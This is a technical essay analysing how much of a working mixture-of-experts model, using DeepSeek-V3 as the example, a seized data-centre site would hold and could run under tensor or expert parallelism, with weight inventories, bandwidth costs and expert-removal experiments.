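# How much of a working AI model one site holds under tensor parallelism and expert parallelism

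## How a model is divided between sites and what each site holds

Tensor parallelism and expert parallelism both spread a large AI model over many chips. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the largest models have far more weights than one chip can store. Under tensor parallelism, each chip stores a slice of every weight matrix, and the chips add up their partial results in each layer. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. Each chip stores some of the experts whole. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, count both among the traditional ways to parallelise a language model. Engineers adopted these methods to save memory and time, but they also mean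 that no single chip has the complete model. If the chips are in different countries, perhaps no single country has it either.

Suppose two countries train or run one model together, with a data centre in each, and one government seizes the site in its country. It gets the chips, the contents of their memory and the software, but loses the connection to the other site, so it holds only a fragment of the model's weights. Under tensor parallelism, that fragment is a tensor slice, a part of every layer. Under expert parallelism, it is an expert subset, which consists of certain experts and normally the parts of the model that surround them. How much of a working model either fragment amounts to depends on how the division works and on layout choices that engineers usually make for speed.

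Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of mid-sized AI powers with a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, and note that data centres networked across borders could pool some of the training. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would spread the project's data centres over the founding countries, with half of them in the United States. It would also encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that no member could take over the data centres and keep the model for itself. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method in which too few shares reveal nothing. Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but an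 ordinary chip needs usable weights in its memory to run a model, so a state that seized a data centre in operation would get whatever weights the chips were using at the time. Splitting the running model would limit how much of it the state could take. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed such splitting in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, for what *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls shared model governance, where training or running a model requires the agreement of all parties.

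The worry about seizure is part of a wider debate over AI data centres abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists theft of model weights among the risks, and also the possibility that host governments may use their legal powers to compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations. Physical attack is another risk. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported in November that President Trump was looking to ban US firms from building AI data centres in foreign countries. Brookings asks which assets can go to which jurisdictions, and on what conditions. A fragment of a model is one such asset, and its value to a host state is hard to judge without knowing what it contains.

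### Inside a layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is no longer near the frontier, but it is a convenient example because DeepSeek (2024) published its full dimensions. It has 61 layers, and its residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide.

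Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It consists of attention heads, 128 per layer in DeepSeek-V3. A head computes a "query" from the current token's vector, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector of each token up to and including the current one. The better the query matches a key, the more the corresponding value contributes to the head's output. An output matrix then converts the outputs of all the heads into one vector of the full width, which the model adds to the residual stream.

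The second sublayer is a feed-forward network, which treats each token on its own. Its hidden units are neurons. A neuron multiplies the token's vector *x* by its incoming weights *a*, puts the resulting number through a fixed non-linear function *f*, and writes its outgoing weights *b*, scaled by that result, into the residual stream. For a network with neurons 1 to *n* the output is

f(x·a₁) b₁ + f(x·a₂) b₂ + … + f(x·aₙ) bₙ.

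Attention has the same additive form, because the output matrix has a separate block for each head and the result is the sum of the heads' contributions. This form makes it possible to divide a layer between sites, since a sum can be split between any two of its terms. Each site computes the terms whose weights it holds, and the sites then add their subtotals.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many small ones. DeepSeek-V3 does this in 58 of its 61 layers, each of which has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, all with 2,048 neurons. The shared expert processes every token. For the routed experts there is a router, which stores one learned vector per expert and proceeds as follows:

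1. It multiplies the token's vector by each expert's vector and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores. (DeepSeek adds a small correction to each score at this point, so that no expert gets far more tokens than the others.)
3. It rescales the eight uncorrected scores so that they add up to 1. These are the weights with which the eight outputs enter the sum.

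The layer's output is the shared expert's output plus this weighted sum, so here too the model adds independent terms. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any given token. Each routed expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, and the 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers add up to about 654 billion weights, or 97 percent of the model. The remaining 17 billion are in attention, the routers, the shared experts, the three ordinary layers and the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

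### The tensor-parallel split

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, describe the usual way to slice a layer. Write the incoming weights of all neurons as a matrix *A*, one column per neuron, and the outgoing weights as a matrix *B*, one row per neuron. Two sites then share a feed-forward network like this:

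1. Both sites start with the same complete vector *x* for each token.
2. The first site holds the left half of *A*'s columns (A₁) and the second site the right half (A₂). Each multiplies *x* by its half and so obtains the complete input to its own neurons.
3. Each site applies the non-linear function to its own neurons. The sites do not communicate for this.
4. Each multiplies the result by its own rows of *B*, the upper half (B₁) or the lower half (B₂). This gives a vector of the full width, but one that lacks the other site's neurons.
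5. The sites exchange these vectors and add them: f(xA₁)B₁ + f(xA₂)B₂. Both now hold the correct output.

Cutting the first matrix by columns and the second by rows saves an exchange between the sites. If the engineers had cut *A* by rows, each site would hold only part of every neuron's input. Because *f* is non-linear, applying it to two partial inputs and adding the results gives a wrong answer, so the sites would need an additional exchange before step 3.

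Attention follows the same pattern. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices that produce queries, keys and values by column, along the borders between heads, and splits the output matrix by row. Each head therefore stays whole and runs at only one site. With two sites, each holds 64 of DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads. Some small matrices serve all heads and can't be divided by head. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per token, and each site needs the full compression matrix.

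The sites add up their results after each sublayer, which makes two sums per layer when the model reads or writes text. Training needs two more sums per layer for the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. If the operator slices every part of a mixture-of-experts model in two, each tensor slice contains half the neurons of every expert and no complete expert.

### The expert-parallel split

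Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and moves tokens between devices. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of communication in each step. After the router picks the experts for a token, the system dispatches the token's vector to the devices that hold them. The system then collects the experts' outputs and combines them into the layer's result. A device receives only the vectors routed to its experts, whereas under tensor parallelism every device works on every token.

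Generation depends on all the devices in the group. When one fails, its experts become unreachable, and Sun and colleagues found that a conventional system had to restart completely, which took 348 seconds in their test. A seizure would therefore interrupt the service on both sides of the border. Both sides could also try the same repairs. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair, used in a recovery system built at Huawei, that needs no new weights. The operator masks the missing experts in the router, which then selects the next-best ones. This reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on how many experts are missing.

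### What sits at each site

In practice operators mix the two methods, and what a seized site contains depends on the mix. The table shows five layouts for splitting a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions between two sites. The percentages are calculated from the weight counts above and exclude small matrices that both sites need.

| Layout | Attention at one site | Routed experts at one site | Share of all weights |
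|---|---|---|---|
| Everything sliced | 64 of 128 heads per layer | Half the neurons of all 256 per layer | 50% |
| Attention copied, experts divided | All heads | 128 of 256 per layer, whole | 51% |
| Attention sliced, experts divided | 64 of 128 heads per layer | 128 of 256 per layer, whole | 50% |
| Attention copied, experts sliced | All heads | Half the neurons of all 256 per layer | 51% |
| Attention and experts at separate sites | All heads or none | None or all | About 3% or 97% |

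In four of the five rows, the seized site has about half of the model, so the number of weights does little to distinguish a tensor slice from an expert subset. They differ in which weights they contain.

The common arrangement is to copy the attention weights and divide the experts. DeepSeek trained its model without tensor parallelism and spread each layer's routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip. For serving, the company splits the attention weights into four slices, one per chip, and copies the set of four many times. In the stage that processes a user's prompt, 32 chips hold eight such sets. Each set fits inside one of DeepSeek's eight-chip servers. A national border would run between servers, so each country would hold complete attention weights even though the layout slices them. To split attention between countries, the company would have to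 deliberately place each set of slices across the border. If the experts were sliced too, a building that held all the slices of an expert would likewise hold the whole expert.

Duplicate experts can give a site more than its nominal share of the model. DeepSeek puts a second copy of the busiest experts on other chips and periodically updates which ones it duplicates, for example every ten minutes. In the prompt-reading stage, this adds 32 copies to the 256 routed experts, one on each chip. If two countries divided those chips equally, each would have room for 144 experts per layer rather than 128, and in the best case for a state seizing its half, all 144 would be different. The extra experts would also be the ones used most in the preceding minutes.

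Duplicate experts also improve reliability. Li and colleagues use them to survive the loss of a chip. To survive the loss of a whole site the same way, an operator would need a copy of every expert at another site, so keeping the service up conflicts with keeping the model divided. With two sites, each would hold a complete set of experts. With three sites and two copies of every expert, each would hold two thirds of the set.

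A site's backups can hold weights that its chips don't. When a lost expert has no duplicate, Li and colleagues' system can reload it from disk, and Sun and colleagues' system can fetch it from a server's main memory. If the disks or servers at one site keep a full set of weights for this purpose, a state that seizes the site gets the complete model, however the weights are divided among the chips. The percentages in the table apply only if the operator has divided the backups as well.

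The last layout in the table is newer. Li and colleagues describe a mode of Huawei's serving platform that runs attention on one group of chips and the experts on another. The expert chips run in an endless loop, waiting for batches of vectors and returning the results. If a border separated the two groups, the country with the experts would hold about 97 percent of the weights but could not run the model. Each expert takes in a vector of 7,168 numbers and returns another. Without attention, the routers and the tables that connect vectors to tokens, that country could not turn a text into the first vector the experts need or turn the last vector they return back into text. The country with the attention weights would have about 3 percent of the model, including the parts that read and write tokens, but most of its layers would lack the routed experts that do the feed-forward work.

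### What it costs to split a model across a border

Engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside one server, or inside a rack whose chips share equally fast links, because the sums require heavy traffic between devices. Narayanan and colleagues calculate that each device sends 8*bsh*(*t* − 1)/*t* numbers per layer, where *bs* is the number of tokens, *h* is the width of the residual stream and *t* is the number of devices that share the layer. For two sites this is 4*bsh*, one full set of vectors for each of the four sums. They advise using tensor parallelism only up to the number of chips in a server, and found that a poor combination of parallelism methods could halve the training speed even with fast links between servers. DeepSeek calls tensor parallelism "costly" and avoided it in training. Its chips exchange data at 160 GB per second inside a server and 50 GB per second between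 servers.

Sites in different countries would have to exchange terabytes of data in every training step. In a step on 4 million tokens, with DeepSeek-V3's 7,168 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number, a site would send 4,000,000 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or about 57 GB, for each sum and receive the same amount. Four sums in each of 61 layers make 244 sums, or 14 TB in each direction per step. DeepSeek used up to 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens per step, or some 63 million tokens, which would raise the total to 220 TB in each direction.

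The link capacity needed depends on how fast the model processes tokens. DeepSeek-V3's main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days on 2,048 chips, or 3.2 million tokens per second. To match that pace, two countries splitting the model by tensor parallelism would have to move 11 TB per second each way, which would fill about 220 of the links that join DeepSeek's servers. Distance also adds delay, because each sublayer has to wait for the previous sum. Serving a finished model needs far less capacity, but each token still takes 122 sums. Light in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km, so at that distance the sums alone would take 0.6 seconds per token, and a user would receive fewer than two tokens a second. Governments that care more about joint control than convenience might tolerate that slow speed.

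Expert parallelism sends less data across the same border than tensor parallelism, but still a lot. With half the experts on each side, nearly every token needs at least one of its eight experts from the other side. Its vector crosses the border and a result comes back, and the backward pass repeats the exchange. If each site handles half of the tokens and adds up its experts' outputs before returning them, the 58 mixture-of-experts layers send nearly 7 TB in each direction in a step of 4 million tokens, about half the tensor-parallel figure. A router that favoured experts at the token's own site would reduce the traffic further. DeepSeek already restricts its router in a similar way, sending each token to at most four servers.

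Both methods are worse than the alternatives for joining distant sites. Pipeline parallelism gives each site a run of consecutive layers, so vectors cross the border once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, 57 GB each way in the example. Data parallelism gives each site a copy of the model and a different part of the training text. Narayanan and colleagues note that the copies need to combine their results only once per batch. For a model of 671 billion weights at 2 bytes each, this moves about 1.3 TB in each direction, however many tokens the batch contains. At DeepSeek's real batch size, tensor parallelism would move more than 160 times as much.

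Partners would split a model between countries for custody, so that no single site held all of it, and would accept slower operation and heavier use of bandwidth in return. Data parallelism needs less bandwidth but doesn't offer this protection, since it can leave a full copy at each site, and seizing one site is then enough to obtain the whole model. Some variants store only a share of the weights on each device, but the devices fetch the missing weights as they work through the layers, so the complete model still passes through every site. The Decoder reported that the start-up Prime Intellect had trained Intellect-1, a small model with 10 billion weights, on computers in the United States, Europe and Asia. A model of that size fits on a single server, so its developers had no need to divide it between countries.

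## What a fragment can compute without the rest

Each layer of a divided model adds up contributions from every site. Once the links are down, a seized site can still run, but with only its own contributions. We can work out from the layers' arithmetic exactly what a tensor-parallel or expert-parallel fragment would compute, but not how useful the result would be as text.

### A tensor slice on its own

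The two-site sum for a feed-forward network extends to any number of sites *t*. Dong, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Low-bit Communication for Tensor Parallel LLM Inference*, write a sublayer's output as a sum of partial outputs, one per device:

y = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₜ, with yᵢ = f(xAᵢ)Bᵢ.

Each partial output has the full width of the residual stream, so site 1 can add y₁ to its stream and go on to the next layer. The site's new owner only has to switch off the step that waits for the other sites. This gives the same result as running the whole model with the outgoing weights of all the other sites' neurons set to zero. Attention works the same way, with heads in place of neurons. So a tensor slice running alone is the original model with (*t* − 1)/*t* of the heads and neurons deleted from every layer, which is half of them with two sites and seven eighths with eight.

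The sums that a lone site skips also keep the sites synchronized. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) notes that all devices hold the same vector after a full sum, but not when they sum only some of the numbers. Two sites that lost contact and received the same prompt would run different models and generally write different texts.

The deleted heads and neurons are effectively a random sample. Swapping two neurons, by moving their columns of A and rows of B together, doesn't change the sum, and training starts from random weights, so nothing sorts the important neurons into one half of the matrix. Removing heads and neurons at random is therefore the right way to approximate a tensor slice. Experiments that remove only the least important parts are too optimistic about how well a slice works.

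An operator could, however, choose how to arrange the parts. *Affinity-Aware Sharding for Delayed Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes Sync-Point Drop, a method that saves time by skipping the attention sum in layers that tolerate it, so that each device briefly continues with only its own heads. Its developers distribute the heads so that each device gets a varied set, and report that this grouping recovered 3 percent of accuracy in a 7-billion-weight model. Partners who feared a seizure might in principle do the reverse and put similar heads at the same site, so that the other site had none of that kind.

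Engineers who run large models treat leftover slices as useless. Li and colleagues keep attention whole on each chip, partly so that a failure leaves no "unusable attention weight shards" in the system. When a group of chips shares an ordinary feed-forward network and one slice is lost, they treat the whole group as compromised and send its tokens elsewhere. These engineers have intact copies and customers who expect full quality, but a state with only a fragment might accept much lower quality.

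### Terms that cancel

A site with half the neurons can compute a result far from half the answer, because the neurons' contributions can be positive or negative. If four neurons contribute 3, −2.5, 1 and −1 to one of the 7,168 numbers in the output, the correct sum is 0.5. A site with the first and third neurons computes 4, eight times the correct value, and the site with the other two computes −3.5.

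Multiplying the output by *t* to make up for the missing sites gives the correct sum only on average. Here it turns 4 into 8. The six ways to give a site two of the four neurons produce 0.5, 4, 2, −1.5, −3.5 and 0. These average 0.25, exactly half the correct sum, so doubling corrects the average. But the state holds one particular pair, and the typical error for a given pair (the root mean square over the six cases) rises from 2.4 to 4.8.

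How much a multiplier helps depends on how closely the two sites' partial outputs align. Suppose the outputs are vectors of equal length, and let *c* be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Multiplying y₁ by 1 + *c* brings it closest to the true sum, and the remaining error is √((1 − *c*)/2) of the true sum's length. Doubling y₁ is therefore right only if *c* = 1, when both sites compute the same thing and either one is redundant. If *c* = 0, it is best to leave y₁ unchanged, which gives an error of 71 percent, while doubling it would give 100 percent. A state that seized one site could not measure *c*, because it would never see the other site's output. It could try different multipliers and keep those that improve the model's predictions, which is already a simple form of retraining.

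Transformers also correct some errors of scale automatically. Before each sublayer, a normalisation step rescales the token's vector to a standard size. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) copies the weights for this step to every device, so a tensor slice includes them. If the residual stream were too short but pointed in the right direction, the next sublayer would still receive the correct input. Missing neurons change the direction, however, and multiplying the stream by a single number cannot restore it.

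Models tolerate small errors in the partial outputs. Dong and colleagues rounded the numbers that eight devices exchange from 16 bits to an average of 4.2 bits, and Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, kept about 98 percent of its performance. A few of the numbers range far more widely than the rest, and the method depends on sending those at full precision. Rounding errors can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel when the devices add up their results. Losing seven of the eight partial outputs would be a far larger error.

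### Errors in later layers and later words

A sublayer takes the residual stream *h*, computes F(*h*), and outputs *h* + F(*h*). A lone tensor slice computes part of F from the correct *h* in the first sublayer, but from a wrong *h* in every later one. In the example with four neurons, the surviving contributions of 3 and 1 were at least correct. One layer later, the surviving neurons receive a distorted vector, so their own contributions are wrong too.

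*Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) has a theorem that, in models with deleted weights, a larger error in one layer usually raises the lower bound on the error in the next. It calls the accumulated effect a "reconstruction error explosion" and concludes that early layers should lose fewer weights than late ones. A tensor slice lacks the same share of the weights in every layer, including the early ones.

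But the error need not grow at every step. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the output of one layer of Meta's open model Llama-2-7B and tracked it through the later layers. Noise of 1 percent generally grew if it entered at an early layer and shrank if it entered at a middle or late one. Noise of 0.01 percent grew wherever it entered. Jing and colleagues think larger disturbances trigger non-linear parts of the network, such as the normalisation, which push the vector back towards states the model learned to produce. The total error still increases with depth when every layer adds its own. They chose 1 percent to match ordinary pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. Deleting half of every sublayer is probably a far larger disturbance, and it is unclear whether later layers would still dampen it.

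Errors also spread from word to word. Attention computes its output for a new token as Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the value from an earlier token *i* and αᵢ is the weight that the head gives it. When parts of the model are missing, both are slightly off, and *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) splits the resulting error into two main parts:

Σ αᵢΔvᵢ + Σ Δαᵢvᵢ.

The first part comes from distorted information about earlier tokens, and the second from attending to the wrong tokens. When the model generates text, a wrong word also becomes input for everything after it. A damaged model might therefore still choose correctly between four given answers but become incoherent over a page of its own writing.

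In a mixture-of-experts model, the routers can magnify the error. Each site has a complete router, but in a tensor slice the router computes its scores from a distorted vector. It picks the experts with the highest scores, so when two scores are close, a small change can replace one expert with another. The slice then runs half the neurons of an expert that the full model would not have used.

### When the vocabulary is divided too

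Tensor parallelism can also split the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. Shoeybi and colleagues divide them by token, so each device stores the vectors for only part of the vocabulary, and an additional sum at the start gives every device the vectors it lacks. DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary has 129,280 tokens, so each of two sites would store vectors for 64,640. Without the sum, every token from the other half would enter the first layer as the same vector of zeros, and the model could not tell them apart. At the output, a site could compute scores only for its own tokens and could never write the others. If each token were equally likely to be in either half, a ten-token phrase would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of falling entirely within the site's half.

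The two halves of the table are unlikely to be equally useful. DeepSeek uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from single bytes by repeatedly joining frequent pairs. If the table keeps that order, its first half contains all the single bytes and most of the common short tokens. The site with that half could spell any text out of smaller pieces, though the model would rarely have seen words spelled that way in training. The other site could not, because it would lack the single bytes. Both tables together make up less than 0.3 percent of the model's weights, so copying them takes little memory, while dividing them adds little overhead and makes a seized fragment harder to use.

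### An expert subset on its own

An expert subset can run alone once its owner masks the missing experts in the router, as Li and colleagues do after a chip failure. The formulas in Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, describe the result. Let aₑ be the router's score for expert *e*, fₑ(x) the expert's output and T the set of the *K* experts with the highest scores. The routed experts of the full model produce

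y = Σ pₑ fₑ(x), with pₑ = aₑ / Σ aⱼ,

where both sums run over T. Now let zₑ be 1 if the site holds expert *e* and 0 if it doesn't, and let T′ be the *K* experts with the highest values of zₑaₑ. The fragment produces

ŷ = Σ πₑ fₑ(x), with πₑ = zₑaₑ / Σ zⱼaⱼ,

where both sums run over T′. The zeros strike out the missing experts, the next best move up, and the division makes the weights add up to 1 again. In DeepSeek-V3, the owner would have to strike out absent experts after the load-balancing correction, since a positive correction could otherwise lift one back into the top eight.

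Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a token. It uses the two highest-scoring experts available and rescales their scores to sum to 1. The full model uses A and B with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If B is at the other site, the fragment uses A and C with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. C gets less weight than B had, which limits the harm. If A is missing as well, the fragment uses C and D with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so two experts with low router scores determine the entire routed output.

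Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, split the error into two parts. When only B is missing, they are

(0.43 f_B − 0.27 f_C) + (0.57 − 0.73) f_A.

The first bracket is the substitution error, from using C in place of B. The second part is the renormalisation error, from giving A too much weight. Tseng and colleagues prove that the renormalisation error is typically small, so they concentrate on substitution. They also prove that the substitution error is at most (1 + ρ) times the combined size of the missing experts' weighted outputs, where ρ is the ratio of the longest expert output in the layer to the shortest. Even if all expert outputs are equally long, this limit is twice the combined size of the missing outputs, because a substitute's output could point in the opposite direction. They describe the limit as conservative,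 and the actual error is close to zero if C produces nearly the same output as B.

### How often the right experts are present

The chance that a token finds its usual experts is easy to calculate if the router picks eight of 256 at random, with every combination equally likely. For a site with 128 experts, the probability that all eight are present is

(128/256) × (127/255) × … × (121/249) ≈ 0.0035.

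The table gives the same calculation for smaller fragments.

| Routed experts held per layer | Average number of the eight present | All eight present | None present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 of 256 | 4 | 0.35% (1 in 287) | 0.35% |
| 64 of 256 | 2 | 1 in 93,000 | 9.6% |
| 32 of 256 | 1 | 1 in 39 million | 34% |

These figures are for one layer. If the draws in DeepSeek-V3's 58 mixture-of-experts layers are independent, only about 18 percent of tokens would have all eight of their experts available in at least one layer, and the chance of having them in all 58 is below one in 10¹⁴². Practically every token would pass through substitutes in nearly every layer, so half the experts would not amount to a model that handles half of all subjects perfectly and fails at the rest.

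Real routers don't choose experts at random. Tseng and colleagues observe that routers choose some experts far more often than others, even though developers usually train models to spread the load. A site with the busy experts would do better than the table suggests, and the other site would do worse. With two sites and no duplicates, the two averages always add up to eight, because each of the eight chosen experts is at one site or the other.

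The router also tends to pick certain experts together. Tseng and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of experts contribute to the same tokens in GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 128 routed experts per layer. These joint terms averaged a third of the size of the experts' individual terms. Placing experts that are often picked together at the same site would reduce traffic across the border, and a token would more often have either all of its experts at that site or none.

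DeepSeek's limit of four servers per token has this effect. The router first picks servers by the sum of the two highest expert scores on each, then picks experts within them. Suppose a border leaves four of the eight servers on each side, and a token uses four servers chosen at random. All four are on the seized side in one case out of 70, or 1.4 percent of the time, which is four times the uniform figure but still rare.

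The expert subset also computes correctly through more of the model than a tensor slice does. DeepSeek-V3's first three layers have ordinary feed-forward networks, which every site would hold in full under this layout, and attention in the fourth layer is complete as well. The fragment therefore computes everything correctly up to the first routed experts, and the first router receives the same vector as in the full model. A tensor slice makes its first error in the first attention sublayer.

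### An inventory of DeepSeek-V3

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) counts the weights in each component, using the dimensions given in DeepSeek's report. A single routed expert has about 44 million weights. The table shows how many billions of weights each site would hold if a component were divided between two, four or eight sites.

| Component | Whole model | Tensor slice: half | Quarter | Eighth | Expert subset: half | Quarter | Eighth |
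|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 327.0 | 163.5 | 81.7 | 327.0 | 163.5 | 81.7 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Three ordinary feed-forward networks | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Vocabulary tables | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
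| Total | 671.0 | 336.4 | 169.1 | 85.5 | 344.1 | 180.6 | 98.9 |
| Share of all weights | 100% | 50.1% | 25.2% | 12.7% | 51.3% | 26.9% | 14.7% |

The tensor-slice columns show a hypothetical case in which the operator slices everything it can, since DeepSeek keeps its routed experts whole. With two sites, a tensor slice has half the heads but 57 percent of the attention weights, because each device keeps a full copy of the compression matrices in the implementation that Zhang and Su analyse. The expert-subset columns show a case in which each site has a full copy of everything except the routed experts.

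Even when the model is split eight ways, the shares of its weights held by an expert subset and a tensor slice differ by only two percentage points. The 17 billion weights outside the routed experts matter more than their number suggests, because the model uses them for every token. An expert subset keeps all of them however many sites share the model, while a tensor slice holds a smaller share of most of them as the number of sites grows.

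The two kinds of fragment differ more clearly in how many weights they use per token. An expert subset still runs every head, the shared expert and eight routed experts, so it uses about 37 billion weights, as the full model does, though some belong to experts the full model would not have chosen. A tensor slice uses about 20 billion with two sites and 6 billion with eight. It needs correspondingly less computation per token, but that is of little use to a state that wants the original model.

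### Why a fragment is not a secret share

Neither fragment offers the protection of cryptographic secret sharing. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide data into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them restore it, while *k* − 1 pieces reveal "absolutely no information". A simple scheme for two holders splits a weight *w* into two numbers that add up to *w*. The dealer draws a random number *r*, then gives *r* to one holder and *w* − *r* to the other, using arithmetic that wraps around within a fixed range, like hours on a clock. Either number alone is random, so seeing just one leaves every value of *w* as likely as it was before.

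Under tensor parallelism, the partial outputs 4 and −3.5 also add up to 0.5, but each site computes its number from trained weights that sit unencrypted in its memory. Those weights are half of what the developers paid to train. Each site also has some information about the half it lacks, because its router still holds the vectors of the absent experts. These vectors show which tokens those experts would have processed, and a state could use them to sort text for training replacement experts.

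Secure multiparty computation can run a model on true secret shares, but Martic and colleagues judged its overhead too high for training large networks. In 2018 they cited figures of more than 24 times the normal computation for this method and more than 1,000 times for computing on encrypted numbers instead. Splitting a model adds much less computation but, as they point out, is only as secure as the missing part is hard to rebuild.

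They also expected this to be easy if the missing weights were spread over every layer, as they are in both kinds of fragment. They based this on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that a network learns to cope without them. The comparison is limited. Shoeybi and colleagues, for example, trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, which switches off one unit in ten, while a site with a tensor slice is missing at least half the units, and always the same ones.

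### What experiments can test

The arithmetic supports the prediction that, without retraining, an expert subset should work better than a tensor slice of equal size. The subset keeps attention whole, makes its first error later, and replaces missing experts with the ones the router rated next best. Those replacements are complete, whereas a tensor slice breaks up the sums inside every expert. However, a tensor slice keeps part of every expert, so no function disappears completely, while an expert subset can lose the only expert that did a particular job. This is a serious objection because some models depend on a few experts far more than on the rest, and the probabilities above were calculated as if all experts were interchangeable.

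Several narrower predictions follow. Deleting random heads and neurons should do more harm than deleting the same number of carefully chosen ones, and multiplying the remaining outputs by *t* should help little. Losing experts should do the least harm where the substitute experts resemble the lost ones. Both kinds of fragment should lose more performance on long generated answers than on multiple-choice questions. Going from two sites to eight should especially harm tensor slices, which lose attention heads with each further division.

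The sizes of these effects cannot be derived from theory, because they depend on how far the sites' partial outputs agree, how much the experts overlap and whether later layers dampen or amplify the errors, all of which result from training. None of the theorems relates an error in a layer's output to wrong answers, either. Tseng and colleagues' upper limit holds even when the damage is negligible, and a lower bound on the error, such as the one in *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective*, does not show which abilities are lost first. A large error in the residual stream may leave the highest-scoring next word unchanged, and a small one may change it if two words are nearly tied.

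## Experiments that remove whole experts

No published study appears to test a real seizure, but engineers often run mixture-of-experts models with some experts switched off. They do this to keep a service going after a chip fails, or to reduce the memory a model needs (expert pruning). In both cases the rest of the model stays in place and the router picks the next-best experts, as it would if a subset of experts ran alone. The experiments differ in which experts they remove, and the results range from slight damage to complete failure.

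### DeepSeek-V3 with half its experts

The closest test to a seizure comes from Li and colleagues, who wanted to know how many experts a service could lose without a noticeable drop in quality. They ran DeepSeek-V3 on ten benchmarks with between 1/64 and 1/2 of its routed experts missing. They masked the missing experts in the router, as they would after a chip failure, and did not retrain the model or adjust its weights. The same expert numbers were missing from every mixture-of-experts layer.

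They selected the missing experts in two ways. The first was to space them evenly, so losing half meant losing every second expert. The second was meant as a worst case. For each benchmark, they counted how often the full model used each expert number and removed the most-used ones. The table shows some of the results with half the experts missing, in percent. The guessing column gives the score for random answers.

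| Benchmark | Guessing | Full model | Every second expert missing | Most-used half missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 58.4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 25 | 64.7 | 54.8 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a text's ending) | 25 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 74.1 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 50 | 81.1 | 77.1 | 73.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths, written answers) | 0 | 64.1 | 52.3 | 11.1 |
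| Average of all ten | – | 68.3 | 63.1 | 54.2 |

With every second expert missing, DeepSeek-V3 keeps 82 percent of its score on GSM8K, although practically every token has to use substitute experts in nearly every layer. With 1/32 of the experts missing, the average score falls by less than half a point under either method of selection. Li and colleagues conclude that a service spread over 32 or more chips can lose one and keep running without that chip's experts. The system built by Sun and colleagues instead restores lost experts from backup.

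Removing every second expert is a reasonable stand-in for removing a random half. Experts, like neurons, have no meaningful order, and expert 12 in one layer has no special connection to expert 12 in the next. A border might still divide the experts differently. If consecutively numbered experts share a server, removing every second expert leaves half of the experts on each server, while a seizure would remove four whole servers and leave the other four intact. Because the router limits each token to four servers, more tokens would then keep all of their usual experts or lose all of them. The experiment does not show whether that would be better or worse on average.

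It also tests only one evenly spaced set of each size, so it doesn't show how much the results depend on which experts are removed. The scores barely change when the share of missing experts rises from a quarter to a half (from 53.4 to 52.3 percent on GSM8K, and unchanged at 79.1 percent on MMLU). This could mean that further losses do little damage, or that the missing quarter happened to include some important experts.

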